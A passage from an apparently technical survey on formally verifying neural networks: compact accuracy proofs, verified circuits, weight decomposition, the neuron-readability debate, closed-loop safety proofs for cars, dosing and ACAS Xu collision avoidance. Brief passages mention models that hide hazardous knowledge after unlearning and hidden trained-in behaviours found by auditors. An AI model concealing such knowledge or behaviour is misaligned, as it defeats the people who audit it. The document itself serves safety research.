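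The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy, but every additional number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64. Gross and colleagues devised 101 strategies that need less computation. One separates the paths through the network and uses a mathematical property of the attention layer to show that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the original sequence. The other 100 also use the explanation of the two circuits. Since attention grows with the size of a number and hardly depends on the last number, a program can consider the worst case for a group of small numbers at once.

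| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Worst cases for groups of numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Attention circuit simplified further | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

Taking the worst case of each term in a score separately can assign two different values to the same number. Interval bounds had this problem in the one-input network, and the correction in the table deals with it here. Gross and colleagues moved the average of one term into the other before taking the worst cases, which doubled the accuracy they could prove.

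Gross and colleagues had less success with the errors that their explanation left over. The matrix that sets the attention weights is a product of several others, and its main component is about 620 times as strong as the next, so keeping only that component is a good approximation. But when they approximated each factor separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large for the proof to be useful. For comparison, ten thousand independent errors of plus or minus 0.01 typically add up to about 1, but they could add up to 100, and a proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show why the errors partly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel. They suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case, which would no longer cover every input.

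For a hazard, even a bound of 95.3 per cent is far too low, because it allows almost 800,000 wrong answers among 16.8 million equally likely inputs. Only a bound above 99.999994 per cent would rule out every wrong answer. The same method can bound how often a network avoids a forbidden output, but the shorter proofs lose far more accuracy than a safety requirement would allow.

### Circuits that a verifier has checked

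Later work used compact proofs mainly to judge explanations. The framework in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) values them because a tight bound reflects an accurate explanation and a short proof reflects a simple one. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of the same networks, and its own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended formal proof to a layer of ReLUs, which the networks of Gross and colleagues lack. The proofs in these studies were written by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks and explores deriving the proof from a crosscoder, a second model trained to split the first one's internal values into features.

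Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the work to a verifier instead. Programs that search for circuits usually remove one component after another, replace its value with a constant such as zero, and make the removal permanent if the output barely changes on some sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues replaced the samples with a proof. They connected the full network and the candidate circuit to the same input and had α,β-CROWN prove that the two outputs stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of each other for every image in a small neighbourhood. They then checked how many of the circuits found by sampling met the same standard:

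| Images | Sampled circuits that met the standard | Components, sampled → proved | Average time, sampled → proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 → 19.2 | 0.2 seconds → 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 → 15.8 | 0.3 seconds → 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 → 29.6 | 0.1 seconds → 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 → 6.8 | 0.01 seconds → 3 minutes |

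Most explanations that fitted the samples failed on some inputs very close to those samples, and adding one to three components usually fixed this. If a proved circuit keeps its scores more than $\delta$ away from a forbidden result, the network avoids that result too. But the verifier has to analyse the whole network to establish the link between the two, so the circuit saves work only if engineers reuse it for several properties of the same images.

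A proved circuit may also not be the only one. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Its components include

$$v_1 = x_2, \qquad v_2 = x_1, \qquad v_4 = x_1 \oplus x_2$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The network combines all its components with $\oplus$, and the result always equals $x_2$. The component $v_1$ is enough to calculate this, but so is the pair $v_2$ and $v_4$, since $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. An analyst who finds one of these circuits has a correct account of the output and may know nothing about the other.

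### Splitting the weights

Circuits consist of existing parts of a network, such as neurons or filters. Another line of research, which began with *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) and continued with *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), splits the weights themselves into new parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a complete language model, although a small one with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum:

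$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

Each component responds to one pattern of incoming values, $\mathbf{v}_c$, and adds a multiple of one pattern, $\mathbf{u}_c$, to the outgoing values. A program looks for simple components that add up to the original weights. The model should need only a few of them for any given text, and removing any combination of the others, fully or partly, should not change the output.

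The words "in any combination" matter because the effects of two components can cancel out. Suppose one component steers a car five degrees to the left and another steers it five degrees to the right. Removing both leaves the steering command unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it by five degrees. An analyst who tried only removing both would therefore dismiss them by mistake.

Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 active components, of which the model needs 205 on average at each position in a text. Many have a recognisable role, such as responding to the word "it". To test the decomposition, they used a program to search for the most damaging way of removing components that were supposedly unneeded. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero if two models make identical predictions. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. At 40.2, the altered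 model gave almost no probability to words to which the original gave high probability.

The language model never removes its own components, so this is not a fault in the model. Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because the search can exploit tiny interactions that hardly ever matter. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand or edit a model. In a proof, however, engineers cannot leave out the other 9,800 or so components as unneeded, because nobody has proved a limit on their combined effect. Bushnaq and colleagues' diagrams of how components influence one another cannot replace the model in a verifier either, because nobody can calculate the output from the diagrams alone.

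*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation by looking only for the components that process a chosen set of data. Engineers could choose data about one hazard, but they would learn little about what the model does with dangerous inputs outside that set.

### The dispute over neurons

New parts are necessary only if a network's own neurons are unsuitable, and for several years most researchers thought they were unsuitable. Anthropic (2023) called many neurons polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in an image network that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons, in the combinations that interfere least. If that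 was right, analysts would have to separate the concepts with a second model before studying them.

In October 2026, Cammarata rejected this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He says the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's. Neurons seem to mix concepts because they branch out as they learn. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

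Cammarata's own project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of neurons in 2023. thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and Cammarata says the new one depends on how strictly one defines a single job and whether one counts weak activations. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda thinks the definition is too loose and still sees several of the examples as polysemantic.

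Other studies support a more moderate version of the claim:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits need no more neurons than they need features from a specially trained second model.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron adds the name "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs are unrelated, but its effect is the same. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.
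- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a language model. Its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They still describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

There is good evidence that neurons are much more readable than researchers believed in 2023, which makes it easier to look for hazards inside a model. This helps less with proofs, because the 2.9 per cent is an average over many texts, and the weak activations could matter a great deal for a particular text. They are left over in the same way as the small errors that ruined Gross and colleagues' shortest proofs.

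### From a detector to the exclusion of a hazard

Suppose analysts find a neuron in a braking network that detects pedestrians. Let $d(x)$ be its activation and $r(x)$ the contribution of everything else, and let the car brake whenever

$$y = 5\,d(x) + r(x) > 0$$

The neuron's meaning alone does not establish that the car brakes for every pedestrian. If $X$ is the set of all inputs with a pedestrian ahead, it is enough to prove that

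$$d(x) \ge 1 \quad \text{and} \quad r(x) > -5 \qquad \text{for every } x \in X$$

The condition on $d$ can fail for rare inputs. Tigges and colleagues generated descriptions of neurons and used them to predict whether a neuron would activate in a passage. The predictions were 95 per cent accurate when the other passages were random text. That is impressive for a short description, but a pedestrian detector that missed one pedestrian in twenty would be dangerous. The descriptions also work best for strong activations, and a half-hidden pedestrian may produce only a weak one. Rare behaviour is also easy to overlook. For example, one neuron that stands for Colorado occasionally responds to tornadoes.

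The condition on $r$ can fail because the rest of the network provides another route to the dangerous output. In the toy steering network, the first unit correctly steers left at 1.23 metres, but the other three units outweigh it. Language models seem to have many such routes. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model can fail every test question and still contain what an attacker needs.

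Components that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Nanda's example is a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires along with a neuron for socks. In the toy network of Hadad and colleagues, let $x_2$ be 1 if a request is dangerous, and let $x_1$ be a coin toss. Then $v_2$ and $v_4$ are each 1 half the time whether or not the request is dangerous, so neither alone gives any information about the danger, but together they determine it exactly. An analyst who described every neuron correctly, one at a time, would miss that this pair encodes the danger.

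Hadad and colleagues partly address the problem of other routes. They can prove that a circuit gives nearly the same output on a particular image whatever values the components outside it take, provided those components could reach the values somewhere in a region of inputs. Only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits from standard methods passed this test, but all the circuits they built with a verifier did. They tested small image networks and acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

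None of these studies proves that a large language model cannot produce a particular hazardous output. The networks of Gross and colleagues have only 8,320 weights, yet the best of their shorter proofs guaranteed an accuracy almost five percentage points below the actual one. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is about 8,000 times larger. It takes texts of up to 512 word pieces from a vocabulary of 50,277, so it has more than $10^{2400}$ possible inputs. Results for larger models are more modest. Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text, which worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor discover behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model and hidden.

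## From a verified network to a safe system

A verified property covers one calculation at a time, but a controller calculates repeatedly, and each command changes the car's position and therefore the network's next input. The network and its environment form a closed loop, which can fail even if each command looks right. For example, a network might always steer towards the lane centre, but so hard that at each step the car moves 2.5 metres for every metre it is off centre. A car that starts 1 metre to the right is then 1.5 metres to the left, 2.25 to the right and 3.4 to the left, and it leaves the road even though every command steers it towards the centre.

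### A proof in two parts

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the whole system as $W(S(N))$. Here $N$ is the network, $S$ is the conventional software around it and $W$ is a model of the physical world. Let $\Phi$ be the safety condition for the whole system, such as staying on the road. Engineers look for a requirement $\psi$ on the network that allows them to prove two statements:

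$$\psi(N) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi(W(S(f))) \;\text{ for every function } f$$

A verifier proves the statement on the left from the network's weights. The statement on the right does not involve the weights, so people can prove it with ordinary mathematics, and the proof still holds after retraining. Only $\psi(N)$ has to be proved again for the new weights.

The requirement $\psi$ plays the same role as the set of intermediate values when engineers cut a network between layers. It must be strict enough that the system is safe whenever the network meets it, but loose enough that a trained network can meet it.

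### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt and colleagues take their main example from Boyer, Green and Moore, who posed the problem in 1990 for a conventional controller. A car drives along a straight road 6 units wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. At each step the wind changes by at most 1, and a sensor measures the car's sideways position with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the current and previous readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity.

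Let $p_t$ be the car's distance from the middle of the road at step $t$, $v_t$ its sideways velocity, $w_t$ the wind and $s_t$ the sensor reading. If $\Delta_t$ is the change in the wind and $e_t$ the sensor error, the model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \Delta_{t+1}$$
$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t + w_{t+1}$$
$$s_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + e_{t+1}$$
$$v_{t+1} = v_t + N(s_{t+1}, s_t)$$

The requirement $\psi$ is that for any current reading $x_0$ and previous reading $x_1$ between $-3.25$ and $3.25$,

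$$|N(x_0, x_1) + 2x_0 - x_1| < 1.25$$

The ideal output is therefore $-2x_0 + x_1$, which equals $-x_0 - (x_0 - x_1)$. The term $-x_0$ brings the car back to the middle, and the term $-(x_0 - x_1)$ cancels its latest sideways movement. If the current reading is 1 and the previous reading was 0.6, the ideal output is $-1.4$, and the network may output anything between $-2.65$ and $-0.15$.

To see why this keeps the car on the road, note that the latest movement, $p_t - p_{t-1}$, equals $v_{t-1} + w_t$. At the next step the car would repeat this movement if neither the wind nor the network intervened, so

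$$p_{t+1} = p_t + (p_t - p_{t-1}) + \Delta_{t+1} + N(s_t, s_{t-1})$$

Let $d_t$ be the network's deviation from its ideal output, so that $N(s_t, s_{t-1}) = -2s_t + s_{t-1} + d_t$. Each reading is a position plus an error. When we substitute, the old positions cancel and only the disturbances remain:

$$p_{t+1} = \Delta_{t+1} - 2e_t + e_{t-1} + d_t$$

The wind contributes at most 1, the current sensor error at most 0.5, the previous error at most 0.25 and the network's deviation less than 1.25. The total is less than 3, so the car is within 3 units of the middle and still on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25, so the requirement on the network applies again at the next step.

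The argument starts with the wind, position, velocity and sensor reading all at 0. After one step, the car's position equals the change in the wind, so the position is at most 1 and the reading is at most 1.25. By induction, the car stays on the road for any number of steps.

### How Vehicle joins the two parts

The two halves of this proof suit different programs. In an interactive theorem prover, people write a proof and the computer checks every step. That works well for the induction but badly for networks. Earlier attempts to describe networks inside the prover Rocq, then called Coq, handled at most 10 or 20 nodes. A verifier can handle a large network but not a car that drives for an unlimited time.

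Vehicle is a language and a set of tools that link the two. Engineers write the requirement once, and Vehicle translates it into a training objective that penalises violations, a query for the verifier Marabou and a statement for a theorem prover. The theorem prover treats the network as an unknown function and assumes only $\psi$ about it. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to the crosswind car, using a network of more than 20,000 nodes. Daggitt and colleagues admit that the problem needs a far smaller network, so the size shows that the theorem prover is no longer the bottleneck, not that the task was hard.

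The requirement for the car also limits the choice of verifier. Over the permitted readings, the ideal output runs from $-9.75$ to $9.75$, so a range for the output alone is almost useless for checking the requirement. The verifier has to relate the output to the inputs that produced it. In 2022 this ruled out the verifiers based on interval bounds, so Daggitt and colleagues started with Marabou.

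By 2026 Vehicle could export to the theorem provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Daggitt and colleagues proved the car's safety in each. These proofs still rely on the verifier's result and Vehicle's translation, neither of which the theorem prover checks. With Agda and Rocq, Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, so that a proof about an old version isn't mistaken for a proof about a retrained one. The links to Isabelle/HOL and Imandra don't yet have this check.

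Daggitt and colleagues consider a mistranslation unlikely because Vehicle's language is small, but the files printed with their paper may contain one. The Agda file scales each reading for the car's network by adding 4 and dividing the sum by 8, so a reading of 1 becomes 0.625. The Rocq file has no brackets around the sum, so by the usual order of operations it adds 4/8 to the reading and gives 1.5. If the missing brackets are more than a printing error, the Rocq theorem is about a car whose network receives the wrong numbers.

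Another objection is that nobody can reason about the network's internal structure inside the theorem prover. Daggitt and colleagues reply that they know of no practical case that needs this. If a network did have meaningful parts, they expect engineers could specify each as a separate component.

### A device that doses an antibiotic

Daggitt and colleagues' second example is a device that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Unlike the crosswind car, which moves in steps, the drug acts continuously. The device's network receives the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The hazard is an overdose, meaning a concentration above a safe limit $C_{\text{safe}}$.

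The model treats the body as a single volume of blood $V_d$, which absorbs the drug at a rate $k_a$ and eliminates it at a rate $k_e$. A dose $D$ adds the following concentration after time $t$:

$$C(D, t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a - k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

This rises to a peak at $t_{\text{peak}} = \ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a - k_e)$ and then falls. The total concentration is the sum over all doses so far. The requirement on the network is that the current concentration $c$ plus the peak of the new dose stays within the limit:

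$$c + C(N(x),\, t_{\text{peak}}) \le C_{\text{safe}}$$

The proof assumes that the time between doses is at least $t_{\text{peak}}$. Every earlier dose is then past its peak when the next one is due, so the concentration left over from earlier doses can only fall. The total cannot exceed the leftover concentration at that time plus the new dose's peak, and the requirement keeps this sum within the limit. The concentration is therefore still within the limit at the next dose, and the argument repeats.

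In the file that Vehicle generated, $k_a$ is 4.5, $k_e$ is 3.5, the volume is 10 and the limit is 30. With these values, a dose $D$ adds at most about $0.0415D$ to the concentration. If the concentration is already 20, a dose of 200 would raise it to at most 28.3, but a dose of 250 could raise it above the limit.

Daggitt and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units to meet this requirement and used Marabou to verify that it did. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. They believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for an unlimited time.

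The two halves don't quite match, though. Marabou has limitations with strict inequalities, so Daggitt and colleagues adapted the requirement. In the generated file, the dose must always be above 0, and when the concentration is above 99 per cent of the limit, the dose must be below 0.001. But if the concentration is exactly 30, any positive dose breaks the original requirement. The excess is at most about 0.00004, which is clinically negligible, and a slightly higher limit in the theorem would probably cover it. A more serious mismatch is that the command printed in the paper gives $k_a$ as 3.5 and $k_e$ as 4.5, the reverse of the file. The same dose has a 29 per cent higher peak with the file's values, so it matters which pair the verifier used.

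The guarantee also has medical limits. The verified range covers only adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh between 50 and 100 kilograms. The Rocq proof works for any distinct positive rates, but each run of the verifier uses one set of values. If the kidneys, which remove vancomycin from the blood, start to fail during treatment, $k_e$ falls and those values no longer describe the patient. A network that gave almost no drug would also meet the requirement, but it would leave the infection untreated.

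### Following the loop for a limited time

Both of these proofs needed a person to find the right requirement and an induction to go with it. Reachability analysis is more automatic. A program starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's outputs for that set, calculates which states the system could reach a moment later, and repeats the process from those states. If none of the calculated sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

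The weakness is that errors build up. In the crosswind car, suppose a program keeps only a separate range for each quantity. After one step the position is within 1 and the reading within 1.25. The velocity is then within $2 \times 1.25 + 1.25 = 3.75$, and after the next step the wind is within 2. The program therefore computes a bound of $1 + 3.75 + 2 = 6.75$ on the position, although the actual position is less than 3. The bound is too large because separate ranges don't record how the network's correction depends on the car's position. Modern tools keep track of much of this dependence, but some error remains at every step.

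Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe a yearly competition for such tools. Five tools attempted 12 problems, with time windows between 0.4 and 40 seconds. In the adaptive cruise control problem, the car ahead slows down and the tools have to prove that the following car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds. All five did so, in 0.07 to 27 seconds, but their proofs don't cover what happens after those 5 seconds.

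Other problems were much harder:

- A drone with four rotors has to reach a set height within 5 seconds and stay there. One tool proved this in 30 seconds and another needed 58 minutes. A third could not prove it from the full range of starting positions.
- A small robot has to drive around an obstacle. The tool CORA took 423 seconds to verify a controller trained in the usual way but only 2 seconds for one trained on sets of states, so training can make a closed loop easier to verify.
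- A spacecraft has to keep below a speed limit that depends on its distance from another spacecraft. No tool proved this for the full 40 seconds. The controller and the motion are fairly simple, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues blame the nonlinear limit.

No controller had more than about a thousand neurons. The field is not growing quickly either: *ARCH26* (2026) reports four tools on 12 problems.

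### Invariants for unlimited time

A proof that a system stays safe indefinitely needs an inductive invariant. This is a set of states that contains every starting state, contains no unsafe state, and cannot be left in a single step. The last condition is the hardest because it involves both the network and its environment.

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, split this condition with what they call a bridge, a statement about which outputs the network can give in which states:

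$$\text{invariant and network} \Rightarrow \text{bridge}$$
$$\text{bridge and environment} \Rightarrow \text{invariant at the next step}$$

The bridge serves as $\psi$, but a program finds it. The program first bounds the network's outputs over the whole invariant and checks whether every next state stays inside the invariant. If the check fails, the program splits the invariant into smaller boxes and repeats the check on each.

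The boxes matter because the bridge has to link outputs to states. Suppose an object at position $x$ moves to $x + 0.1a$, where $a$ is the network's output, and must stay below 0.95. If $a$ can reach 2 somewhere in the invariant, the program has to allow for an object moving from 0.95 to 1.15 until it separates the states near the edge. The analysis may then show that $a$ is never positive there.

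Zhou and Tripakis tested this on an object that moves through a two-dimensional maze. They used nine network sizes, each with and without random variation in how far the object moves. Their program settled each of the 18 cases in less than six seconds, proving 17 invariants and showing that the other was not closed. Without the split, a general-purpose solver took 52 seconds for the smallest network without variation. It hit the one-hour limit for every network with more than 56 neurons in each of its two layers, while the split worked for layers of 1,024.

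For comparison, they ran two reachability tools on the version without variation for 50 steps. Each tool finished within seconds but failed to prove safety for two of the nine networks, because the sets it calculated had grown too large.

This method is fast, but a person has to supply the invariant. In the maze, it is a rectangle slightly smaller than the safe area. For a more complex system, finding one can be the hardest part of the work. A failed invariant also doesn't show that the system is unsafe, because the object may never reach the states from which it could escape.

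### Reusing a proved control strategy

For some systems, control engineers have already worked out which actions are safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from such a result. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. People can use it to prove that a control envelope, which states the actions allowed in each situation, is safe for unlimited time.

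Take a car that closes on the car ahead at speed $v$ from a distance $p$, and that can brake at a rate $B$. In a simplified envelope, it may accelerate at a rate $a$ for the next $T$ seconds only if it could still stop closing in time afterwards:

$$p - vT - \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 > \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2B}$$

With $v = 10$ metres per second, $B = 5$, $a = 2$ and $T = 1$, the right-hand side is 14.4 metres. At 50 metres away, the left-hand side is 39 metres, so the car may accelerate. At 25 metres, it is 14 metres, so the car may not accelerate, although it can still brake safely.

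Teuber and colleagues' method VerSAILLE requires the network to choose an action the envelope allows in every state that satisfies the envelope's invariant. If it does, the safety proof for the envelope also applies to the network. Standard verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot handle the squares in the formula. A second method, Mosaic, replaces the curves with straight lines, placed so that no violation is missed, and divides the problem into linear ones. If a verifier reports a violation, Mosaic uses exact arithmetic to check whether it is real or caused by the approximation.

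For cruise control, the analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds and either proved safety for unlimited time or found every region with a violation. The comparison with the competition is imperfect because here the car ahead drives at constant speed. A controller that steered a Zeppelin in gusty wind did very well on average, but the analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space. Teuber and colleagues discovered only through verification that unlikely gusts could make it fail. They also used the method for aircraft collision avoidance.

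| Approach | Length of the guarantee | What people must supply | Largest network | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability, in the competition that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe | Up to 20 seconds in the problems solved | Equations of motion and starting states | About 1,000 neurons | Under a second to 58 minutes |
| Vehicle, by Daggitt and colleagues | Unlimited | Requirement on the network and a proof in a theorem prover | Over 20,000 nodes | Mostly human work |
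| Bridges, by Zhou and Tripakis | Unlimited, in steps | Invariant | Two layers of 1,024 neurons | Under six seconds |
| VerSAILLE and Mosaic, by Teuber and colleagues | Unlimited, in continuous time | Proved control envelope | 270 ReLUs | 47 to 300 seconds for cruise control |

The approaches can't be ranked by network size, because the crosswind car and the maze are much easier tasks than collision avoidance, for which Teuber and colleagues verified their largest networks. Each approach also lacks something that another provides. Teuber and colleagues criticise Vehicle for accepting only linear properties. Daggitt and colleagues reply that Vehicle now accepts nonlinear ones, but that the verifiers that handle them don't yet support the standard format Vehicle needs. They also point out that Teuber's group joined its two proofs by hand, with no program to check that they fit together.

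### Systems that see through a camera

In all these examples, the network receives physical quantities such as positions and speeds. If the position comes from a camera, a second network has to estimate it from the image, and that network's error takes the place of the sensor error. A perception contract is a limit on this error that keeps the closed loop safe. For the crosswind car, the contract would require the estimate to stay within 0.25 of the true position.

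Some errors matter more than others in this loop. If the current error can be 0.5 instead of 0.25, its term in the bound doubles from 0.5 to 1, and the car can be 3.5 units from the middle. A constant error does much less harm because its two terms partly cancel, leaving $-2e + e = -e$. A camera that always places the car 0.75 units too far to one side would keep the total at $1 + 0.75 + 1.25 = 3$, provided the first reading had the same error. The engineers would also have to verify the controller for readings up to 3.75. A contract based on the loop can therefore allow larger errors than a general accuracy requirement. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea with a program that learns contracts from sample images for a lane-keeping vehicle and a farm robot.

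Proving that a network meets its contract is much harder, because engineers again have to define which images the proof covers. The standard test case is TaxiNet, a network that uses a camera image to estimate a taxiing aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. Two studies of TaxiNet avoid this problem in different ways.

Katz, Corso and colleagues, in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), trained another network to produce a runway image from the aircraft's position and heading. They joined this generator to the controller, and the combined network had few enough inputs for existing tools to verify. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it would not cover a patch of glare that the generator never learned to produce.

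In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network mistakes one position for another. They measured these rates on a set of images and used them to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The result reflects the network's real mistakes, but it is only as representative as the images. Like Pai's calculation for the sign-warning system, it also treats mistakes at successive moments as independent.

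### The model of the world as a premise

Every proof about a closed loop assumes that its model of the world is right. Suppose the crosswind changes by 1.5 in one step instead of 1. The network has not changed and still meets its requirement, so $\psi(N)$ remains true. The wind's term in the bound is what fails, and the total becomes

$$1.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3.5$$

The car can now be half a unit off the road. The sensor can also read up to 3.75, where nothing is known about the network's output, so one strong gust can end the guarantee for every later step. The car could still stay on the road, since with an exact sensor and no deviation by the network it would be only 1.5 units from the middle.

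To bring the total back to 3 in stronger wind, engineers could train a network that deviates by less than 0.75 and verify it again, or buy a sensor with an error of at most 0.083.

The car could check the premise while it drives, but not very well. It can calculate

$$s_{t+1} - 2s_t + s_{t-1} - N(s_t, s_{t-1})$$

which equals the change in the wind plus $e_{t+1} - 2e_t + e_{t-1}$. If all the assumptions hold, this is never more than 2 in either direction, so a larger value proves that one of them has failed. A change of 1.5 can easily stay below that threshold. Only a change of more than 3 is certain to exceed it, because sensor errors can hide up to 1.

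Some of the model's premises are false for a real car. The model treats the car as a point, so when it is 3 units from the middle of the road, half of a real car would already be over the edge. The wind can also grow without limit. If it rises by 1 at every step, it reaches 100 after 100 steps, and the car stays on the road only because the model lets the car move against the wind at any speed.

A verification result can depend on how the controller's timing is modelled. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that four tools in the 2025 competition proved that a controller brings a pendulum into the required range within half a second and keeps it there. These tools modelled the controller as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and holding it constant between updates. The fifth tool, immrax, modelled the command as changing continuously, and found a starting position from which the same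 controller brings the pendulum into range too late.

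## Aircraft collision avoidance: a case examined in full

One of the most studied neural controllers is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that determines when an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid another. Researchers first proved properties of single outputs, and later examined what happens when the aircraft follows the controller's outputs for a minute or more.

### A table compressed into 45 networks

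ACAS Xu belongs to a family of systems meant to replace TCAS, the collision avoidance system that all large commercial aircraft must carry. Its rules come from a lookup table rather than being written by hand. A program calculated the expected cost of each advisory, or instruction, in a very large number of possible encounters and stored the results in the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes up over 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained neural networks that imitate the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

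The system works from seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation, which is zero if they are already at the same height
- the previous advisory

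There are five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. A network scores each advisory, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

The designers divided this function by input region. As *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes, each network replaces the part of the table for one previous advisory and one interval of the time to loss of vertical separation. Five advisories and nine intervals give 45 networks. Each network takes the other five inputs and has 300 ReLUs. The previous advisory is the system's own last output, so each output helps determine which network runs next.

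The division was meant to make the system faster, and it may not be the best way to divide it. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) converts the tables into exact decision diagrams. The program that ordered the variables put the time to loss of vertical separation last, which suggests that this variable has little influence on the advisory.

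Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it requires a turn. Overall accuracy hides this weakness because most states need no turn. The tables in this comparison have ten values for the time to loss of vertical separation and the networks have only nine, so the networks may have been trained on a slightly different version, which could explain part of the disagreement.

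### Three of the ten properties

The hazard is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally without vertical separation. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks, including these three:

| | Property 3 | Property 5 | Property 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 1,500 to 1,800 | 250 to 400 | 0 to 60,760 |
| Direction of intruder | Within 3.4° of straight ahead | 11° to 23° to the left | Behind, 135° to 180° to the right |
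| Intruder's relative heading | Within 2.4° of opposite | Within 0.3° of opposite | Within 5.7° of the same |
| Own speed (feet per second) | At least 980 | 100 to 400 | 600 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | At least 960 | 0 to 400 | 600 to 1,200 |
| Required output | Any turn | Strong right | Clear of conflict or weak left |

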